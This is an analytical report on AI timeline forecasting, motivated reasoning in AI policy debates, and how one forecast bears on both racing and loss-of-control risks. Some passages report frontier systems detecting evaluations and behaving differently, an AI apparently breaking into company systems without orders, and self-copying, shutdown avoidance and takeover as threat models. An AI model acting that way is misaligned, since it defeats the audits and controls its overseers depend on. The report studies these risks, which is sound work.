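Narayanan and Kapoor's argument held up better over the year, because it never depended on progress in the laboratory stopping. Their main claim is that everyone else is slow to adopt what the laboratories produce, and some evidence still supports it. Zhou Li reports that only 13 percent of companies in the European Union use AI, although the figure is much higher in China and the United States. The comparison with electricity fits less well for AI that does research inside a few companies, since those companies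 don't have to wait for the rest of the economy to reorganise.

Their confidence about control has weakened more, most obviously because of the attack on Hugging Face in July. Rendall and colleagues add that frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently, which makes audits less reliable. Developers did regain control, so ordinary methods haven't failed altogether, but they didn't prevent the break-in.

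To be consistent, sceptics who accept this evidence should raise their estimates of both dangers. AI that can break into a company's systems without orders could presumably also break into a rival state's systems if told to. If Narayanan and Kapoor decided that agents might escape human control, but still said that no country could gain much from having better agents, they would owe the same explanation that Lindqvist does.

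## Deciding whether motive explains the pattern

Suppose an audit confirms that Ruth Calder, the invented senator, expects superintelligence by 2030 whenever she talks about the rival, but dismisses it whenever she talks about safety. Her critics may be right that she does this because she wants the data centres but not the tests. However, people with nothing to gain also give inconsistent forecasts, for instance when they hear one danger described in more detail than another. "Motive" could also mean either that Calder has talked herself into each forecast or that she privately holds one and tells each audience whatever helps her case.

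Psychologists call this kind of self-persuasion motivated reasoning. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argues that people who want to be accurate use the beliefs and methods they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion use the ones most likely to produce it. Kunda also thinks people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a seemingly reasonable justification for it.

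That limit is loose for AI timelines. Calder couldn't persuade herself that the rival has no computers, but qualified people disagree by decades about when superintelligence will arrive, so she can find a respectable argument for either 2030 or 2090.

Strategic speech is telling each audience whatever helps the speaker's case. It includes lying and milder practices, such as an advocate mentioning only the helpful evidence. Motivated reasoning is largely unconscious, and the speaker believes what she is saying when she says it. In *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan writes that goals can influence careful analysis as well as gut reactions, and that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion it supports.

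### Disliking the solution

The experiment closest to Calder's case concerned climate change. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) proposed that people sometimes deny a problem because they dislike the remedy usually proposed for it. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes the test. Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a policy for dealing with it. Some evaluated a carbon tax or another form of regulation, and others evaluated a policy that relied on the free market, for example through new green technology.

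When the remedy was regulation, 22 percent of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55 percent when the remedy was the free market. Democrats' beliefs were the same in both cases.

Campbell and Kay found a similar effect among liberals. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent break-ins if the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

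In the AI debate, people can use the forecast that superintelligence is near to argue for more data centres or for compulsory safety tests. Someone who dislikes regulation might find the forecast more believable when it is used to argue for data centres. Lindqvist, who campaigns to halt advanced AI, might doubt reports of the rival's progress because she dislikes the arms build-up that people propose in response.

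But each participant saw only one remedy. The experiment shows that a group's average belief can depend on the remedy, but selective belief requires the same person to hold both forecasts. Some of those Republicans might have noticed the inconsistency if they had answered after seeing each remedy.

The samples were also small, with fewer than 200 people in each experiment. With 30 Republicans in each group, for example, a gap of 33 percentage points has a margin of error of about 23 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 56 points.

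Later work suggests that climate messages have modest effects. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, ran five replication studies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that three highly cited strategies persuaded people. They then tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects varied little between political parties. None of them increased donations to environmental causes.

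Campbell and Kay are among the co-authors. The results cover a range of messages and several attitudes, so they are not conclusive about solution aversion in particular. They are still a good reason not to expect 33 points from a similar experiment on AI.

A survey answer can be strategic too. A Republican who has just read about a carbon tax may say the temperature figure is wrong to object to the tax, while privately believing the figure. So even a controlled experiment doesn't fully separate motivated reasoning from strategic speech.

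### Stopping the search early

People can also reach a conclusion they want without misjudging any evidence, if they stop looking once the evidence favors it. In an experiment from Peter Ditto and David Lopez's 1992 paper *Motivated Skepticism*, people read unflattering information about a student, one card at a time, and could stop once they had made up their minds. People who liked the student kept turning over cards, hoping to find something nice to say. Those who disliked him stopped after a few cards, according to the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description on Decision Science News.

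In another experiment, people put saliva on a paper strip that supposedly tested for an enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. People for whom this meant bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

To see how much this habit could matter, suppose half of all published AI forecasts say superintelligence is near and half say it is far away. Before each hearing, Calder reads up to four forecasts chosen at random and stops when she finds one that suits her. Her chance of finding one is 1 − (1/2)^4, or about 94 percent. Her chance of finding both a "near" forecast before the hearing on data centres and a "far" one before the hearing on safety tests is 0.94 × 0.94, or about 88 percent.

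She would have quoted real experts accurately both times, so an auditor who checked only her citations would find nothing wrong. The auditor would also have to ask what else she had read.

### Whether intelligence makes it worse

Senators with expert staff, or executives with doctorates, might be better than other people at constructing convenient arguments. Kahan and his colleagues produced the best-known evidence for this. They asked people to interpret the results of an invented study of either gun control or a skin cream, and varied the correct answer at random. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of the figures such tests use.

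| Cities | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

People in a hurry compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. The participants had to work out the percentages themselves, and doing so leads to the opposite conclusion.

In Kahan's study, people who were good with numbers did better than others on the skin cream, and on gun control when the correct answer suited their politics. When it didn't suit their politics, their advantage disappeared. Kahan concluded that people use their reasoning ability to defend the positions of their side. (A side need not be a party. In an explanation for the Cultural Cognition Project, he doubts that many people define themselves by ideology, and treats political outlook as a stand-in for the groups they actually belong to. In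 the AI debate, these might be a profession or a circle of colleagues.)

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list ten independent replications, of which one (in Australia) succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results. One of the failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, tested 1,114 Democrats and Republicans on questions about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics, and found no significant differences between the two groups.

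Kahan and a co-author replied that such studies often used small or unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people, twice as many as in the original study, from a nationally representative American panel. One of the original researchers had agreed beforehand that the panel was suitable. The new study used the original numbers and added health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation as topics.

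People who were better with numbers gave more correct answers, and their advantage was almost exactly the same whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the result went somewhat against Kahan's theory. Politics made a difference of about 19 percentage points among people with below-average numerical ability. Among the rest, the difference was about 2 points, which could easily be chance.

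Overall, people were still 9 points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their side, or 8 points after the researchers allowed for what people already believed about the topic. So there is decent evidence for a moderate political bias, but little evidence that clever people have more of it. A critic therefore can't treat an executive's intelligence as a sign that his forecast is a rationalisation.

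### The same data without a motive

Stagnaro and colleagues had to account for earlier beliefs because those beliefs can make someone who wants only the truth look politically biased. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) make this objection more generally in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. Researchers often describe the same study to everyone, but tell some people that it reached a conclusion they like and others that it reached one they dislike. Or they attribute the same information to a friendly party for some people and an unfriendly one for others. Either change affects both the reader's motives and how well the information fits what the reader already believes, or how reliable its source seems.

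Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can illustrate this. Suppose a new study concludes that superintelligence will arrive by 2035. Ada and Ben both read it, and neither cares what the answer is. Before reading it, Ada thought arrival by 2035 was 80 percent likely, and Ben thought it was 20 percent likely. Both gave the study a 50 percent chance of being sound. Assume that a sound study reaches the right conclusion 90 percent of the time and a bad one does so 50 percent of the time.

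For Ada, the chance that a sound study would say "by 2035" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 percent. For Ben it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26 percent. A bad study would say it 50 percent of the time in either case. The probability that the study is sound, now that they have read its conclusion, is therefore:

- Ada: 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.50) = 60 percent
- Ben: 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.50) = 34 percent

If the study had reached the opposite conclusion, Ben would have said 60 percent and Ada 34. Both have followed the rules of probability, but an observer would see them praise the study when it agreed with them and criticise it when it didn't.

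Ben's belief about superintelligence still moves towards the study's conclusion, from 20 percent to about 37, and Ada's rises to about 90. If Ben's belief had stayed the same or fallen, that would need further explanation, and motive would be one possibility. But Ben may also have started at 20 percent because of wishful thinking years ago, and the calculation would be the same.

A similar objection applies to Campbell and Kay's experiment. A Republican who sees a temperature forecast next to a carbon tax may suspect that environmental campaigners produced the forecast, and so trust it less.

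The objection also justifies some unequal demands for proof. Suppose a senator wants to be 90 percent sure of a danger before acting on it. If she already thinks it 80 percent likely that the rival is racing, she needs evidence that is 2.25 times as probable when the rival is racing as when it isn't. If she thinks loss of control is only 20 percent likely, that ratio must be 36. She can therefore honestly ask for evidence sixteen times as strong for loss of control as for racing.

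Different starting beliefs can explain why two people read the same study differently, but they do not excuse Calder. She is one person, and the date by which somebody builds superintelligence is the same whether a hearing concerns data centres or safety tests. Unless she learned something between the hearings, she brought the same starting belief to both.

### What surveys about AI can add

Surveys show that people who worry more about AI also tend to be more supportive of regulating it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a 1-to-7 scale. Support was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. People who considered AI a high risk were more supportive, as were people who knew more about it. Trust in technology companies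 made no significant difference.

A correlation between worry about AI and support for rules is usually taken to mean that people want rules because they are worried. Solution aversion would produce the same correlation with the causation reversed, since people who dislike rules would talk themselves out of worrying. Both could be happening, and researchers can't tell them apart from a single survey.

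*Understanding support for AI regulation*, a 2025 European analysis, gives some reason to think that party loyalty matters less on AI than on climate. Support for legal rules depended largely on whether people thought current EU regulation was adequate, and the researchers concluded that people weren't simply following partisan cues. However, attitudes seemed more ideological and emotional among people who saw AI mainly as a risk than among those who saw it mainly as an opportunity.

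Experiments can provide better evidence about cause. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which presenting automation as a threat to jobs increased support for AI regulation among people who knew more about technology. This shows that the presentation can affect which policy people want. It doesn't show that the presentation changed how soon they expected powerful AI, and a person can reasonably want more rules after hearing about a danger they had overlooked.

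None of these results involves a rival country, so they provide little evidence about the half of the pattern that concerns competition. To test for selective belief directly, researchers could give all participants the same forecast of superintelligence, followed by one of two proposals chosen at random: build data centres to beat China, or make safety tests compulsory. They would then ask how likely superintelligence is by 2035. A month later, the same participants would read the forecast again with the other proposal and answer the same question. The forecast doesn't change, so each person's two answers should be about the same.

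Such an experiment would need roughly 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the two groups in the first round. About 35 per group would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one Campbell and Kay reported.

People can consistently want both to stay ahead of China and to have safety rules, so a poll that finds majorities for both does not show inconsistency. Questions about forecasts can test for it, but the same people must answer both versions. Suppose 60 percent of respondents say superintelligence is near when a question mentions China, and 40 percent of the same people say so when it mentions safety tests. The share who changed their answer could be anywhere from 20 to 100 percent, because the totals don't show how many switched in each direction.

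### From the average person to one senator

We can learn little about a named official from even a strong experimental result. In the climate experiment, 78 of every 100 Republicans doubted the temperature figure when the remedy was regulation, and 45 of every 100 doubted it when the remedy was the free market. So 45 of the 78 would presumably have doubted it under either remedy. The other 33 doubted it because of the remedy, assuming that nobody would doubt the figure only when the remedy was the free market. If we pick one of the 78 at random, the chance that solution aversion made the difference is 33 ÷ 78, or 42 percent.

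So even with an effect as large as any experiment is likely to find, the accusation would be wrong more often than right. If the true effect were 4 points, the accusation would have about a 5 percent chance of being right.

These figures also come from members of the public answering a survey. A senator has advisers, donors and a voting record to defend, which could make the bias stronger or weaker. The experiments do establish that the mechanism is common enough, on the left as well as the right, to deserve investigation. Showing that it explains a particular person's position requires evidence about that person.

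Critics mention a financial stake more often than any other evidence of motive, but it is usually weak evidence. Nearly every AI executive has one, including those whose forecasts are consistent. Suppose we start with a 20 percent chance that motive explains an executive's inconsistency, and that 95 percent of motivated executives have a stake, compared with 80 percent of the others. Learning that this executive has a stake raises the chance only to 23 percent. A stake is stronger evidence about a senator or an academic, because fewer of them have one. It is also more informative when someone keeps repeating a forecast that costs them money, but then it counts against motive.

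Timing can be much more informative. Suppose a speaker moves their AI forecast later within a week of a bill that threatens their business, when nothing relevant has happened in AI. If we would see this in 30 percent of motivated cases and 5 percent of others, the same 20 percent probability of motive rises to 60 percent. All these inputs are invented, and someone who already suspects the speaker will be tempted to choose numbers that support the suspicion. The critic also has to rule out real news first. In a year like 2026, relevant AI news comes out almost every week, so one well-timed change is weaker evidence than a series of them.

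The most telling sign of motive is probably that someone judges the same source by different standards depending on the question. Suppose Calder cites a survey of AI researchers in January to show that superintelligence is close, then calls the same survey guesswork in May. She can't use Ben's excuse that the study conflicted with what he already believed, because she has judged one survey, about one event, in two ways. An auditor should still check whether someone published a serious criticism of the survey between January and May.

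Distinguishing motivated reasoning from strategic speech still requires private records. If Calder's staff wrote in May that she still expected superintelligence by 2030 but shouldn't say so at the hearing, she was speaking strategically. If she called it science fiction in her own notes that month and imminent again in July, she had probably persuaded herself both times.

Critics usually want the accusation to be true, so they are prone to motivated reasoning too. Kahan warns that learning about motivated reasoning makes us anything but humble if we see it only in people who disagree with us.

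## Choosing one timeline from the forecasting literature

An audit like Calder's can show whether somebody uses the same forecast for both questions, but not which forecast they should use. Anyone who first considers how a date would affect their argument about China or safety will be tempted to pick evidence to match. It is safer to choose a definition, collect forecasts, check who made them and how accurate those forecasters have been, combine the forecasts, and write down the result before asking what follows from it.

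### A definition that someone can test

In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report made nine predictions for the next 12 months, ending with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody can say what would make the prediction wrong. This matters because the report grades its own predictions. It counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

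Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was vague in a similar way. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for predicting anything, but had to construct a more precise version that events could falsify. (It thought that version was unlikely to come true.)

The Forecasting Research Institute has a better test. It regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

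- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, judged by 2025 performance.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

AGI has arrived when more than half of the panel votes that it has, and this vote will eventually take place. The standard is somewhat higher than matching skilled humans, but it is close to what this report has meant by AGI so far.

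A footnote in the same article gives a stricter definition, describing AGI as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Questions about a future vote can also cause confusion, because people answering them have to predict a panel's opinion. The Institute had to revise its first panel report and the announcement *Introducing LEAP* after an error about the framing of such a question.

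### What forecasters say now

The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

It would be easy to quote this as "experts expect AGI in 2050", but those dates leave out the 20 percent chance of no AGI this century. Multiplying by 0.8 gives about a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the overall chance doesn't reach one half until about 2057. (Medians from separate answers don't multiply exactly, but this is near enough.)

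Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, gives a much earlier date. A copy of its page from April 2026, kept by Longterm Wiki, shows an estimate of August 2032 from about 1,800 forecasters. According to The Decoder, the Metaculus definition requires a system to have robotic skills, such as assembling a car from instructions, and to pass a Turing test in which the judge tries to expose it as a machine. The panel's definition of AGI requires no physical skills, so the Metaculus definition is stricter in at least one respect. Metaculus forecasters still expect AGI decades sooner than the panel does, and much of that gap probably comes from who is forecasting.

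The AI Futures Project has the shortest timelines of the three. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates coding and reaches superintelligence during 2027. In August 2026 it mainly extrapolated how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, thought AI made programmers twice as fast, that the part of the speed-up above 1 was doubling every five months, and that AI could replace programmers at a speed-up of about 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

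Three months later the group changed its mind because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had deep access to Anthropic. It estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a factor of two is a large speed-up. (Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment.) Progress comes partly from extra computing power, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so on a simple model their labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries then run out sooner, which raises the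 requirement to perhaps ten times. She writes that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

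Their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November, so a large update was reasonable. But the new forecast relies heavily on one report about one company. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues also offer several simple extrapolations, most of which give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Most of these also use Anthropic data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

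Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is a little more cautious about the same evidence. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and says it would surprise but not shock him if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028. He also lists several things that people call a "timeline", and one person can honestly give a different date for each. They include the time until AI takes over AI research, until humans can no longer change the outcome, and until AIs are visibly in charge.

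METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows how much these forecasts depend on the model behind them. Its model has 8 parameters, while the one the AI Futures Project was using had 33. In the larger model, changing one disputed parameter could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

| Forecaster and date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
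| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | When will most of the panel agree that AGI exists? | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| The same panel's superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus, April 2026 | When will someone build, test and publicly announce the first general AI system? | August 2032 |
| METR, February 2026 | When will AI do 99% of AI research and development? | About 2032 |
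| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | When would a company rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human ones without AI? | Probably 2027, without a slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Will AI be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028? | 35–65%, without a slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Will a superhuman AI researcher arrive in 2027? | Somewhat under 50% |

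Several of these sources have interests that could bias their claims. Anthropic supplied much of the November evidence, and according to Cotra it said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. A company selling shares benefits from appearing to progress quickly, though this claim also invites regulation. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, and short timelines strengthen the case for one. In August the AI Futures Project conceded that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose their parameters. This possible bias is a good reason to use the group's forecast alongside others rather than on its own.

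### What the METR trend can and cannot tell us

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled humans on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and work out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a human expert five hours. The original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

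METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse when the work called for judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

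The doubling rate seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

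Successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equally hard, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Someone who extrapolated from progress in the easier range would have underestimated the difficulty of later progress.

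The larger problem is that no particular horizon means AGI. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon corresponds even to fully automated coding, which is partly why it looked for other methods. AI also seems to perform worse in real workplaces than on the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own work, none met the standard it sets for employees.

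The panel's definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation, so these workplace results are probably more relevant to it than the chart. The chart counts for more in forecasting a superhuman AI researcher, since much of AI research is software. But choosing research directions still takes judgement, and models did worst at that.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides the best early record. According to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the Institute, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about threats to humanity over four months, in four stages designed to reward both accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

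In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a check of the tournament's near-term forecasts. Experts had expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters, the people with the best general forecasting records, had expected it in 2035. It happened in July 2025. On four questions about AI tests, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25 percent, and superforecasters about 10 percent. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more.

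The panel's newer forecasts have the same fault. In spring 2026 the panel predicted the length of the longest task that any model would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

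The experts also predicted that AI would reach the 8-hour mark in 2030, and the superforecasters predicted 2028. Getting from 3.1 hours to 8 takes 1.4 doublings, so if this measure also doubles every four months, AI would have reached 8 hours in about October 2026. Even at seven months per doubling, it would get there in early 2027.

Specialists have underestimated progress too. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50 percent time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR already estimated about 12 hours for the newest model, though the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra acknowledges that her forecast was too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

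The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75 percent. In the scenario, the Chinese government also consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which hasn't happened as far as the forecasters know. They have moved their dates both earlier and later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

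The Metaculus forecast changed the most, but the change came between 2022 and 2023, when its median moved from mid-2057 to October 2031, according to The Decoder. By April 2026 the median was August 2032, so three years of rapid progress had hardly changed it.

Experts underestimated how well AI would score on tests with checkable answers, which justifies moving their AGI forecast earlier. Their record doesn't show how much earlier, because AI has improved fastest on such tests. The AGI forecast depends on how well AI can do every desk job in the economy, including work where models still fall short.

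### Agreeing about dates but not about danger

The tournament left a large disagreement about AI risk unresolved, so the Institute arranged an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. Its 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes 22 participants, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

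At the start, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25 percent among the worried participants and 0.1 percent among the sceptics. After weeks of reading, discussion and searching for the source of their disagreement, the medians were 20 percent and 0.12 percent.

Timelines can't explain much of this gap, because both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans at most cognitive work this century. If each group gives that a 90 percent chance, the worried group must put the probability of catastrophe, given such AI, at about 22 percent, and the sceptics at about 0.13 percent. If both groups gave it a 100 percent chance instead, neither number would change much.

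Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would severely harm humanity, such as by causing a collapse in population or very low wellbeing. Their disagreement was largely about whether AI could cause a catastrophe as soon as this century.

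A shared timeline therefore settles P(S), the chance that somebody builds superintelligence by the end of 2030, but leaves open the conditional probabilities, for which forecasts are scarce. Metaculus asked how many people would be alive five years after AGI, and 41 forecasters gave a median of 8.79 billion. This shows that the typical forecaster expects no mass death, but the median would be the same whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 percent or 30 percent, because it doesn't reflect how bad the worst cases are.

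METR (2025) ran a pilot with the Institute that used conditional questions more deliberately. Eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and what would happen to society, if AI achieved certain results in AI research. Such questions bear on both debates, because a sudden acceleration could widen a country's lead and leave less time to keep control of AI.

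The AI Futures Project estimated in August that Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones and that China had around 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. In November Lifland and colleagues added that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model. On loss of control, Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a veteran alignment researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

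None of these is an estimate of P(rival first|S) or P(loss|S). A forecasting platform could ask for both directly, with questions such as "If the panel agrees by 2035 that AGI exists, will a Chinese organisation have built the first such system?" and "Within five years of that vote, will an AI system cause at least 100 million deaths?"

### A worked combination

This example uses the panel's definition of AGI and a forecast that assumes nobody deliberately slows development. That assumption suits anyone deciding whether to slow down, because a forecast that included a slowdown would already assume part of their decision.

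The timeline draws on forecasts from the panel's experts, Metaculus and the AI Futures Project. We have to fill some gaps in each to get figures for the same dates.

- The experts' first quarter of probability runs from spring 2026 to 2039. We spread it evenly over those years, do the same between 2039 and 2050, and multiply by 0.8 to allow for AGI never arriving this century.
- Metaculus gives a 50 percent chance over about six years and four months. A constant chance of roughly 10 percent a year, in every year that AGI hasn't yet arrived, produces the same result.
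- The AI Futures Project's range of 35 to 65 percent before 2028 has a midpoint of 50 percent. If that date passes without AGI, we use the Metaculus rate from then on.

| Source | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | 2% | 7% | 14% | 22% |
| Metaculus | 17% | 40% | 65% | 80% |
| AI Futures Project | 50% | 64% | 79% | 88% |
| Average | 23% | 37% | 53% | 63% |

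The combined chance passes one half around the end of 2034. Weighting the sources equally is a defensible judgement. The experts are the broadest group, but they answered before the autumn's evidence came out and have underestimated the pace of progress on AI tests. The AI Futures Project is the most up to date but relies heavily on a single redacted report. The combined figure for 2030 is 52 percent without the experts, 36 percent without Metaculus and 24 percent without the AI Futures Project. It is therefore best stated as roughly between a quarter and a half, since a more precise figure would require knowing which forecasters to trust.

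The result also depends on how the milestone is defined. The table below uses the same three sources and changes only the milestone, assuming that each one arrives a set time before or after AGI.

| Milestone | Assumed gap | Chance by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | One year before AGI | 41% |
| AGI | None | 37% |
| Superintelligence | One year after AGI | 33% |
| Superintelligence | Three years after AGI | 23% |
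| Superintelligence | Ten years after AGI | 0% |

Two people could agree completely about AGI and still differ by 33 percentage points about superintelligence. The zero comes from using a fixed gap, and a real forecast would leave a small chance. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that automates its own research to improve very quickly, while others expect shortages of computing power to slow it down. A gap of three years is a compromise between these views.

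Wording alone can have an even larger effect. In an autumn 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. The forecast for machines being able to take over every occupation didn't reach 50 percent until 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should have been much closer.

The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Experts gave an average of 35 percent to levels 9 and 10 together. If the industrial revolution belongs at level 9, which is debatable, they consider transformative AI by 2040 more likely than AGI by 2040, to which they gave about 22 percent. This is coherent, because many specialised systems could transform society even if none of them was an AGI. But someone who quoted the 35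 percent when discussing China and the 22 percent when discussing safety would seem to have changed their forecast, even though the two figures are for different events.

The entry then reads, "5 December 2026. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, the probability of AGI, as the panel defines it, is 23 percent by the end of 2027, 37 percent by 2030, 53 percent by 2035, and 63 percent by 2040. The probability of superintelligence is 23 percent by the end of 2030."

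It helps to write down in advance how the probabilities should change. If 2027 ends without AGI or a slowdown, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 should fall to (37 − 23) ÷ (100 − 23), or about 18 percent, unless other evidence has come in. Anyone who still says 37 percent in January 2028 should be able to name that evidence.

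## What one estimate implies for racing and for safety

Someone who gives superintelligence a 23 percent chance by the end of 2030 has to use that figure to estimate both the risk of a rival's dominance and the risk of losing control. Suppose they also accept the earlier illustrative inputs, a 25 percent chance that the rival is first and a 50 percent chance that it then dominates. Suppose too that they see a 20 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence. The chance of rival dominance by 2030 is then 2.9 percent and the chance of loss of control is 4.6 percent, both too large to ignore.

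A different timeline would change both results by the same proportion, so changing the timeline can't show which danger is larger or whether racing would help. Answering those questions requires an argument about how racing affects each danger.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They accept two of those assumptions for the sake of argument. The first is that superintelligence would give its first developer lasting dominance. The second is that governments are fairly rational, care most about their own survival, and understand what superintelligence could do. Without the second assumption, a rival government would have no reason to race.

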